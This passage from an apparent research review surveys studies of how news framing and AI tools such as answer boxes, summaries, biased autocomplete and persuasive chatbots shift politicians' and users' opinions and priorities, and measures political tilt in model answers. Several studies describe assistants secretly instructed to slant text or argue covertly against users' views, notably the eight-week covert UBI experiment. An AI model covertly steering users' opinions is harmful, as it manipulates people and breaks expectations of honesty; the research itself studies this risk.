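Coming from a newspaper gave information an advantage in the three-country experiment, but media coverage was the least popular subject in Denmark. These results seem to conflict mostly because the researchers varied different things. The three-country experiment varied the source of the same information, while the Danish experiment varied the information in emails that every candidate received from the same university.

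The Danish "media" report gave the number of articles about schools or climate change that had appeared in regional newspapers over six months, along with some recent headlines. A councillor might read every article about local schools and still have no use for a count of them. Candidates had probably seen much of this coverage already, whereas they could learn something new from a summary of pupils' well-being in their region.

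The popularity of the public opinion report may even support the idea of a media channel effect. If politicians watch the news partly to learn what voters care about, they should be at least as interested in a report that describes voters' views directly. In Denmark, the click rate for the public opinion report was 3.3 points higher than for the report on media coverage.

Other differences between the studies make a precise comparison impossible. The Danish candidates mostly read their own email, while national politicians often have staff to do it. Statistics may also be especially attractive when a university offers them, because people expect academics to be good at statistics. No candidate interviewed said they clicked because of the sender, but the researchers accept that they can't rule out that it mattered.

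The Danish results suggest that officials would welcome summaries of statistics from an AI tool. The results don't show that newspaper coverage would make officials ignore an issue or take less interest in a statistic.

### The disease problem

Framing can influence how people respond to an issue that already has their attention. The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published it in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved:

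- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Another group read about them in terms of deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Programme D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 people will die.

Programmes A and C are the same, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. Programmes B and D are also the same. All four save 200 people on average, since B and D offer a one-third chance of saving all 600. Yet 72 percent of the first group chose the certain option, compared with only 22 percent of the second.

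Tversky and Kahneman explained this by arguing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Suppose the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so people prefer certainty. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of two-thirds of √600, or 16.3, so the gamble seems less bad.

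The disease problem changes only how the facts are described. Most framing in politics is looser, because it stresses one true consideration over another. An assistant that attributes sewage spills to underinvestment gives the adviser different information from one that attributes them to heavy rain, and she might reasonably respond differently. Evidence from the disease problem therefore does not show how strongly this kind of framing would affect her.

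### When frames compete

In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to opposing frames. They asked participants about a proposal to limit urban growth and about a hate group's request to hold a rally. Some participants read only one side's arguments, while others read both. For the growth proposal, a strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and a strong argument against was that it would raise housing costs.

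A single strong frame moved opinion considerably, but when participants read equally strong frames from both sides, the effects tended to cancel out. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people read it. Repeating a weak frame did little to help it against a strong one, and a weak frame could backfire by drawing attention to how poor the argument was.

People in politics usually hear competing frames. If a minister blames water companies for the spills, the companies will soon blame rainfall. An AI summary could give the adviser both explanations in two sentences. This remedy works less well for agenda-setting, because the adviser can't weigh arguments about groundwater if the summary leaves groundwater out.

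### Whether politicians resist framing

The three-country survey also included nine further experiments on how framing affects what politicians choose to read. Politicians paid more attention to conflicts between political actors than to conflicts between other people. They also paid more attention to messages that held political actors responsible for a problem. These patterns mostly held across issues and countries.

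Attention to conflict depended partly on whether a politician's party was in government. Conflict attracted more attention than consensus only among opposition politicians, who can use it against the government. Conflict between political actors attracted more attention from members of governing parties, perhaps because they want to know who is attacking them, even when they would rather avoid a fight.

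This is compatible with Helfer's finding that blaming parliament made no detectable difference. The three-country researchers asked politicians what they would read, whereas Helfer asked Swiss politicians to rate what they would act on. A politician has good reason to read a report that blames her party, but also good reason not to raise it in parliament. The Swiss experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

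Outside the laboratory, Sevenans and Vliegenthart (2015) found a similar pattern in Belgium and the Netherlands, where news coverage had more influence on parliamentary questions when it stressed conflict. The researchers didn't choose which stories stressed conflict, so part of the effect may come from the underlying disputes, which would have interested politicians anyway.

Experience does not seem to make politicians less susceptible to framing in the disease problem. Researchers gave the problem to members of parliament in countries including Belgium and Canada, and to samples of ordinary citizens. Describing the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved shifted both groups' choices by about as much. Averaged over both versions, 63 percent of the politicians chose the gamble, compared with 54 percent of the citizens. The confidence interval for the politicians ran from 53 to 71 percent,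 which implies a sample of only about 110, so the evidence that politicians are more willing to take risks is weaker than the evidence that framing affects them.

An experiment with 440 American local politicians also found that the two descriptions changed their choices. Reminding some of the politicians that they were accountable to voters made them more willing to take risks, but only if they wanted to run for re-election.

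Politicians are therefore not generally immune to framing. But the disease problem measures which option someone chooses, not how important she thinks disease is compared with housing or defence. The tests of conflict and responsibility are closer to agenda-setting because they measure which messages get attention. They suggest that a politician would give more attention to an AI summary headed "Opposition blames minister for sewage spills" than to one headed "Sewage spills rise", even if the text underneath were the same.

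### Why it matters that other people see the news

Researchers explain the media channel effect mainly by what politicians believe about other people. Politicians may treat coverage as a sign of voters' priorities, or expect it to change them. They may also see a chance to embarrass an opponent in front of an audience that is already paying attention. Even mistaken beliefs of this kind can affect politicians. Sevenans argues in *Policymakers’ Responsiveness to Public Priorities* that politicians' perception of public opinion ultimately drives their behaviour.

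None of the experiments tested these motives separately. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) write that there is little doubt the media can influence politicians' priorities, but that the exact mechanisms are much less well understood. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits what the Danish candidates said about having to follow a press they distrusted.

When a national newspaper leads with fertiliser in groundwater, the environment minister's adviser can expect letters from constituents, calls from journalists and a question from the opposition. She has to prepare for these even if she thinks the story is exaggerated. She has no reason to expect such reactions if an AI assistant puts groundwater first in a private answer, so she can respond only to the information itself. Politicians in the three-country experiment were in a similar position when a report came by personal email.

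Estimates of how news affects politicians may therefore overstate the effect of private AI answers, because they include the pressure of publicity. The size of the overstatement is hard to judge, since the 0.59-point difference measures interest in reading one item, and publicity could easily matter more when a politician decides what to say in parliament. The effect of the information itself would remain, and the large gap between the housing and diversity items suggests that a message's topic matters more than its source.

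An AI answer can also restore some of the effect of publicity. If the adviser reads in the answer that three newspapers have covered groundwater this week, she will start thinking about voters and journalists again. She might do the same if she believed the opposition's staff were asking the same assistant the same question and getting the same list.

Privacy also has a disadvantage, because nobody outside the minister's office can object to an AI's answer that only the adviser has read. When a newspaper exaggerates or omits a problem, other people can see the mistake, and a rival party or an association of hydrologists has a reason to complain.

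## AI summaries, writing assistants and chatbots as influences on users

An environment minister's adviser may ask an AI assistant about groundwater and read its answer without opening any of the sources. She may then let the assistant complete her sentences as she drafts a memo, or argue with it about what to recommend. Researchers have tested each of these uses on members of the public, mostly by measuring whether the tool changed people's opinions.

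### Answer boxes and voice assistants

In 2014, Google began showing a box above its search results with a single answer to the user's question. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such boxes, and spoken answers from assistants like Amazon's Alexa, could change votes. As in the first ranking experiments, Americans chose between Australian politicians they barely knew.

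In the first experiment, 421 people searched using biased rankings, and about half of them also saw an answer box with the same bias. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 48.7 percent with the box and 44.1 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. But people who saw the box opened fewer pages, an average of 3.35 instead of 4.25.

In the second experiment, the search results alternated between the candidates, so any bias came from the box. VMP was 38.6 percent among the 119 people who saw a box, which would be a net gain of about 19 percent of the group if the candidates started level. The boxes were blunt. One began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and gave almost no information about her. Participants' ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not move significantly towards the favoured candidate, so many people may simply have followed a recommendation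 in an election that didn't affect them.

The third experiment used an imitation of Alexa and a different pair of Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Participants picked questions from a list of ten and listened to the answers. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 43.8 percent after one biased answer, 59.5 percent after four and 65.8 percent after six.

These are very large effects, but at least one answer in each pair must have been false. The researchers wrote each pair by swapping the candidates' names. In one version, Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States and Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and the other version reversed this. An American who believed either version had a sensible reason to change their vote. The experiment shows how far a few false statements can move people who know nothing else about the candidates. The effect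 could be different for an adviser who already knows something about water policy, or for anyone whose assistant gives accurate but selective answers.

### Summaries above search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came much closer to testing selection alone in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

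A control group of 396 people saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary of either the benefits or the harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each summary using only the headlines and snippets on the page. The summaries therefore added no information, and any effect came from what they selected and repeated.

Participants then rated the product or practice, said how likely they were to use it, and gave their views on a policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk. Compared with the control group, they moved towards the summary's side by the following amounts, in standard deviations (SDs):

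| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Reading about the harms and reading about the benefits both clearly shifted attitudes, in opposite directions. The two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart, though both had the same twelve results in front of them.

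Xu and colleagues report that summaries of harms also detectably changed intentions and policy support. The two estimates for summaries of benefits were small, and the true effects could easily be zero. The gap between 0.04 for benefits and 0.23 for harms could also be due to chance (p = 0.097), so it is too early to conclude that harms are more persuasive.

Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle had a smaller effect than including it at all. Moving a summary of harms to the top lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points on the six-point scale. The difference was smaller and uncertain for a summary of benefits, and placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

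Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. However, participants were asked about their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced their answers. They couldn't click on the results and typically finished the survey in under five minutes. An official who checks the sources might be influenced less, while one who reads only the summary would see no opposing results.

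### Writing with a biased assistant

Unlike a summary, a writing assistant supplies words that users may adopt as their own. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested text biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

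*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group saw an AI assistant suggest phrases of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring standardised tests, and could accept a phrase by pressing tab. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list, then wrote without help.

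On a five-point scale, people who had the assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a smaller effect. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group.

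The reason writing adds to the effect of reading is uncertain. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to match what they had written, or infer their opinions from it. Another possibility is "biased scanning", in which the suggested viewpoints become easier to recall. This resembles the accessibility account of agenda-setting. If biased scanning is the explanation, an assistant that keeps offering the adviser sentences about sewage could make sewage come to mind first when she next ranks the minister's problems. The experiments did not test this, and they measured only short-term effects on opinions.

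### When warnings help

Most participants did not notice that the writing assistant was biased. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers therefore warned some people in the second experiment about the bias before they wrote, and told others right after. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

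This contrasts with the alerts on biased search rankings, which removed over 40 percent of the effect. A warning has also made a chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of the message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

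Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, which may explain why the warning worked. Someone who believes a chatbot favours the other party has a motive to object, and each reply contains a claim they can dispute. Someone using a writing assistant to finish a sentence about school tests has less reason to argue with the phrase it suggests. The experiments can't confirm this explanation because they differ in too many other ways, including their topics and the content of the warnings.

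Even the strongest warning message left almost three-quarters of the effect in place. ChatGPT had been told to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists, so the warning also protected beliefs that economists consider wrong. A warning that makes people distrust a tool can lead them to reject accurate information along with the slant. Participants who saw the strongest warning also became 0.24 SD less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

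Simply telling people that AI wrote a message seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelled messages were no less persuasive, even though most people believed the label.

### Slant in accurate answers

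In the autocomplete experiments, researchers instructed the assistant to take a side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens without such an instruction. The study gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

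One group read text from Wikipedia. A second read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in the role of a historian and teacher, with no political instruction. A third read GPT-4o summaries written from a liberal perspective, and a fourth read ones written from a conservative perspective. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, but they differed in framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

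| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| AI, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| AI, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| AI, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

In Shu and colleagues' study, the average rose by a tenth of a point, from 3.47 to 3.57, on a scale where 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal. They describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but both averages lie about halfway between the two.

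The comparison also can't show which text was slanted. If Wikipedia's account of the strike was slightly biased against the strikers, a neutral account would have made readers more liberal by comparison. The experiment establishes that two accurate descriptions of the same event that a reader might reasonably trust can leave people with slightly different opinions about current issues.

In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell said he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect and was a little surprised to find one. He thinks the effect appeared because few people know the events summarized, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. He also said that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, which his experiment could not test.

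### Openly persuasive conversations

Chatbots have much larger effects when they argue openly for a position. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models that were current in 2025 on 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote between 600 and 800.

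In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points compared with a video on an unrelated subject. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase moved opinion by 13.6 points. The campaign video for that issue failed to display, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants, which gave an effect of 5.9 points.

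These comparisons favour the chatbot because a participant who reads 600 words and types several replies spends longer on the issue than someone who watches a 30-second video. Chen and colleagues show that a conversation persuades more than an advertisement, but not that it persuades more per minute of attention.

The second experiment tested newer models on people who disagreed with the chatbot's position. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. The effect also depended on the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11.0 when told to persuade with information. Claude seemed slightly more persuasive when told to use information.

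Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. These people chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI was still reliably more persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts AI's lead at about 5 points.

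Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this lead to how quickly AI can produce large amounts of information. Human experts who had practised against the AI tied with it once the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. GPT-5's weaker performance when told to rely on information seems to conflict with this explanation, but a model that already provides plenty of facts may gain nothing from being told to provide more.

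AI influenced donations as well as opinions. In the final experiment, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

Most of these measurements came soon after the conversation, but Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed up with some participants five weeks later. A conversation with an earlier Claude model had raised support for policies favourable to immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and more than half of that increase (0.21 points) remained. It made no difference whether the chatbot had introduced itself as a human or an AI.

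### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these conversations, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how a slanted assistant affects people who use it for their own purposes.

Researchers built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks.

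For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to do this only in passing, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. At the end, participants in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

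| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The covert argument may have had no effect on support for the monthly payment.

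One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested economic topics for conversation, which raised the proportion to 60 percent by the end but left 40 percent who never received the treatment.

This explains only part of the difference. If the covert instructions affected only people who saw a mention of UBI, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 SD, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The amount of argument probably accounts for much of the rest. UBI came up in an average of 3.0 conversations for people whose assistant argued in favour and 1.8 for those whose assistant argued against. Each mention was a passing remark, whereas the open conversation was entirely about UBI.

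The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If it faded as the immigration effect did, about 0.20 SD would remain after five weeks, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert influence can work when people are already discussing the subject. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. They instructed it to be more positive about the subject with some participants and to give others a balanced account. The first group ended 0.17 SD more favourable, and 0.10 SD of that effect remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of the open conversation about UBI, and five times the effect of covert arguments in ordinary use.

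Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash. Their evidence is good for the general public and a subject like UBI. It also partly answers Tadepalli's argument that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly cautions that turning this ability into real influence may be difficult. Chen and colleagues identified the same obstacle in 2025. They estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but that campaigns would find it much harder to get large numbers of voters to talk to one.

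The conclusion applies less well to people who work on policy. An official who uses an assistant to research water policy raises the subject herself, perhaps several times a day. She is more like the participants who discussed social media than like a voter planning a holiday.

An assistant can also change which issues seem important without waiting for an opening in the conversation. To argue about UBI without arousing suspicion, the assistant had to wait for a suitable moment. But when the adviser asks for the five most pressing water problems, any answer includes some problems and leaves out others, so each request exposes her to the assistant's selection.

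The experiment is also only a weak test of whether small effects accumulate over time. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no clear growth, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. But a typical participant in the covert group went weeks between mentions, or never saw one. If most of each small effect disappears within days, mentions that far apart would not build on one another. An assistant that repeated the same emphasis every morning might produce a different result, but we can't estimate how different from this experiment.

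### Comparing the effects

The main results are:

| Study | Design | Outcome | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Biased answer box above balanced results | Vote for an unfamiliar candidate | VMP of 38.6 percent | Immediately |
| Xu and colleagues | One-sided summary against no summary | Attitude on a health issue | 0.25 to 0.27 SD | Immediately |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Biased autocomplete against writing alone | Opinion on standardised testing | Almost 0.5 points out of 5 | After writing |
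| Shu and colleagues | Ordinary AI summary against Wikipedia | Opinions on related issues | 0.14 SD | After reading |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Open conversation against unrelated video | Support for immigration policies | 0.36 points out of 5, then 0.21 | Immediately, then after five weeks |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Open conversation against unrelated video or blank page | Support for the policy position argued | 20.3 and 13.6 percentage points | Immediately |
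| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI against professional canvassers | Real donations | Nearly three times as effective | After the conversation |
| Velez and colleagues | Covert arguments in ordinary use | Opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD | At the end of eight weeks |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | Opinion of UBI | 0.36 SD | Immediately |

The table doesn't give a precise ranking of the tools because the comparison groups differ. Shu and colleagues compared two ordinary texts, which is the relevant comparison when someone switches from an encyclopedia to a chatbot. Xu and colleagues compared a deliberately one-sided summary with no summary. Commercial search engines don't normally prompt their models to list only harms, so their summaries would probably have smaller effects than the one Xu and colleagues tested.

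### Opinion is not importance

These experiments measured opinions, beliefs, intentions, votes and donations, all of which can change while a person's priorities stay the same. Their reported results don't include how important people considered an issue compared with others.

Velez and colleagues could also have missed a change in how important people considered UBI. They counted a change of opinion as an effect only if it went in the direction the assistant had argued. But arguments for and against UBI both draw attention to it, and according to agenda-setting theory, either could make it seem more important. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask all three groups to rank UBI among other issues. The summaries of benefits and harms could also have made their topic seem more important, though in that case even the control group saw a full page about it.

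*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* is slightly more relevant, because it concerns how firmly people hold their views. Conversations with AI on issues including housing and immigration made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, even though some of the chatbots had instructions to strengthen those beliefs. But confidence is different from importance, so the adviser could become less sure how to deal with groundwater and more convinced that the minister must deal with it soon.

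A budget task in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) comes closest to measuring priorities. Republicans and Democrats talked freely with an AI model that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither, without knowing which. They gave their opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a budget among areas that liberals and conservatives tend to fund differently. The budget task resembles a decision that officials make, and it forces a choice because money for one area is unavailable to another.

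A budget share still reflects other judgements besides importance. A participant might consider public safety the most important area but give it little because she thinks the police already have enough money or doubts that more would help. The models in this experiment also leaned towards one political side, so a change in the budget could come from persuasion about what government should do. An agenda-setting experiment would instead vary how much attention the assistant gave each area while keeping its political slant the same.

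## Which issues and arguments AI models emphasise

An AI tool can change which issues an adviser attends to only if it emphasises different issues from those she would otherwise read about. If an assistant listed the same water problems as the newspapers, in the same order, replacing the newspapers with it would probably not change her priorities.

### Chatbots compared with search engines and the news

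In a study published in 2026, Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compared how chatbots, search engines and news websites covered Norway's 2025 election campaign. For ordinary questions, all three gave very similar prominence to issues and candidates. The main difference was that the news media concentrated on the large parties, whereas chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention.

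The similarity disappeared when a question included personal details, such as the user's occupation or ideology, and the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties depending on those details. Geiß also surveyed a small number of voters and concluded that chatbots had little impact at the time, because few people used them and most of those who did asked ordinary questions.

An adviser's questions are less likely to be ordinary in this sense. If she mentions that she works for the environment minister, or pastes in a draft memo, she reveals her occupation and perhaps her politics. A tailored answer may be more useful to her than one written for any voter. But if she says she works on sewage, the assistant may tell her more about sewage, and she could mistake this for a sign that sewage matters more than other problems. Geiß warns of a similar risk for voters, whose prompts could start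 "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity".

Whether a chatbot's emphasis differs from a search engine's also depends on the search engine. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues used bots to search for phrases such as "most important issues US elections 2024" from 15 counties before the 2024 US presidential election. They classed each issue in the results as Republican or Democratic, depending on which party's voters cared about it more in surveys. Republican issues made up 83 percent of the mentions on Google, while Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were fairly balanced. Much of Google's skew came from the economy, which counted as a Republican issue although it matters to voters of both parties. Without the economy, the Republican share on Google was 62 percent.

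Microsoft's Copilot chatbot gave a mix of issues close to Bing's, so switching to Copilot from Google would have changed the issues a user saw far more than switching from Bing. The estimates for chatbots are rough because Damião and colleagues collected only 77 chatbot answers about the US election, compared with 2,903 pages of search results.

AI search tools also draw on different sources from ordinary search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that they cited government sites such as congress.gov less often for political queries. Google's AI summaries drew more on news outlets such as *The New York Times* and Politico, while its Gemini model drew more on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. An adviser who used to find an inspectorate's report might now read a newspaper's account of it, which could shift her attention towards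 whatever is in the news. But this evidence is indirect, since different sources can cover the same issues.

### Arguments within an answer

Two answers about the same issue can emphasise different arguments. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) call this distribution of emphasis "argument salience". They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, on 28 contested topics such as capital punishment, austerity and school uniforms.

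An existing dataset supplied a list of arguments on each topic, which a professional debater had written. There were 243 in total, 127 for the proposals and 116 against. Each model answered neutral questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" under six length conditions, with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words and no limit at all. Each model answered every question five times at each length, which produced 6,645 answers after refusals. The researchers then measured:

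- Coverage: the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts. An argument that the answer mentions only to rebut does not count.
- Priority: how reliably a model keeps an argument as its answers get shorter. A "core" argument appears in at least three of the five answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words.
- Elaboration: the share of an answer's words that go to each argument.

Suppose the list for a proposed fertiliser ban contains six arguments. Three are in favour: a ban would protect wells, water would be cheaper to treat, and farmers have good alternatives. Three are against: crop yields would fall, food prices would rise, and small farms would go bankrupt. An assistant might write:

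> Banning the fertiliser would keep nitrate out of wells and cut the cost of treating water. It would also lower crop yields and raise food prices. Some say small farms would fail, but subsidies could prevent that.

This answer asserts four of the six arguments, so its coverage is 67 percent. It spends 11 of its 37 words on arguments for the ban and 10 on arguments against, counting only phrases that state an argument, such as "keep nitrate out of wells". The adviser then asks for no more than 25 words:

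> Banning the fertiliser would keep nitrate out of wells and cut the cost of treating water, though crop yields would fall.

Coverage is now 50 percent. Both sides still appear, but the assistant has left out food prices and small farms, and it gives 11 words to arguments for the ban and 4 to arguments against. The word limit meant it had to omit something, and a different choice would have favoured the other side.

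In the experiment, no model asserted more than 58.4 percent of the listed arguments, even with a limit of 1,000 words. On average, the models covered between 25 and 33 percent of the arguments in answers of up to 100 words, and between 41 and 50 percent in answers of 300 to 500 words.

Answer length affected coverage more than the choice of model did. With the 1,000-word limit, Claude wrote 881 words on average and Grok 280, which explains most of the difference in their coverage. Asking for a longer answer brings in more arguments, but with diminishing returns. Claude covered 31 percent of the arguments in answers of up to 100 words and 57 percent in answers of 700 to 1,000 words.

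Low coverage is not always a fault, because some of the listed arguments contradict each other. The list for capital punishment includes the claims that it prevents crime and that it does not, and that it saves money and that it wastes money. A good answer might assert one claim and rebut its opposite, which would lower its coverage.

Consistent omissions are more worrying, because an adviser who asked for a short answer several times would probably keep missing the same arguments. Depending on the model, 26 to 35 percent of the arguments were not asserted in any of the model's 20 answers on the topic, which had limits of 50 to 200 words.

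### The political direction of the emphasis

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also checked whether the emphasis favoured a political side. Where a topic allowed it, they classified its arguments as libertarian or authoritarian on social questions, and as left or right on economic ones. They calculated a "tilt" for each model, which is positive when the model gives more emphasis to libertarian or left arguments.

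The dataset contains slightly more libertarian and left arguments than authoritarian and right ones, so even a model that treated every argument alike would have a small positive tilt. The researchers used this as their baseline. Averaged over the eight models, the results for priority and elaboration were:

| Measure | Average tilt | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, social | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
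| Priority, economic | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Elaboration, social | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Elaboration, economic | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The size of these values suggests that tilt is the difference between the two sides' emphasis divided by their combined emphasis. If so, a tilt of 0.31 on economic arguments means that about 66 percent of the words went to left arguments and 34 percent to right arguments. Equal treatment would have given left arguments 53 percent and right arguments 47 percent.

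Every model was above the baseline on both measures. The same was true of coverage, except that Grok 4 fell slightly below the baseline on economic topics. Answers also tended to begin with a libertarian argument (62.5 percent of the time) or a left one (57.3 percent). The tilt is unlikely to be a fluke, at least on these topics, because it appears in models from different companies.

The economic results are less certain because only nine of the topics had a clear left and right side. The researchers measured emphasis against a baseline that treats all arguments as equally good, so a model that emphasised well-supported claims would have a libertarian tilt if the evidence happened to favour libertarian arguments on several topics. Every question named its issue, so the results don't show whether a model would raise capital punishment or austerity if asked about the country's main problems.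 Some of the models were old when the researchers ran them in July and August 2026, particularly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer asserted, dismissed or omitted each argument. On a sample of 200 judgments, it agreed with each of two human annotators about 93 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 90.5 percent of the time. Agreement fell to about 80 percent when the model judged that an answer dismissed an argument, but the humans found those cases just as difficult.

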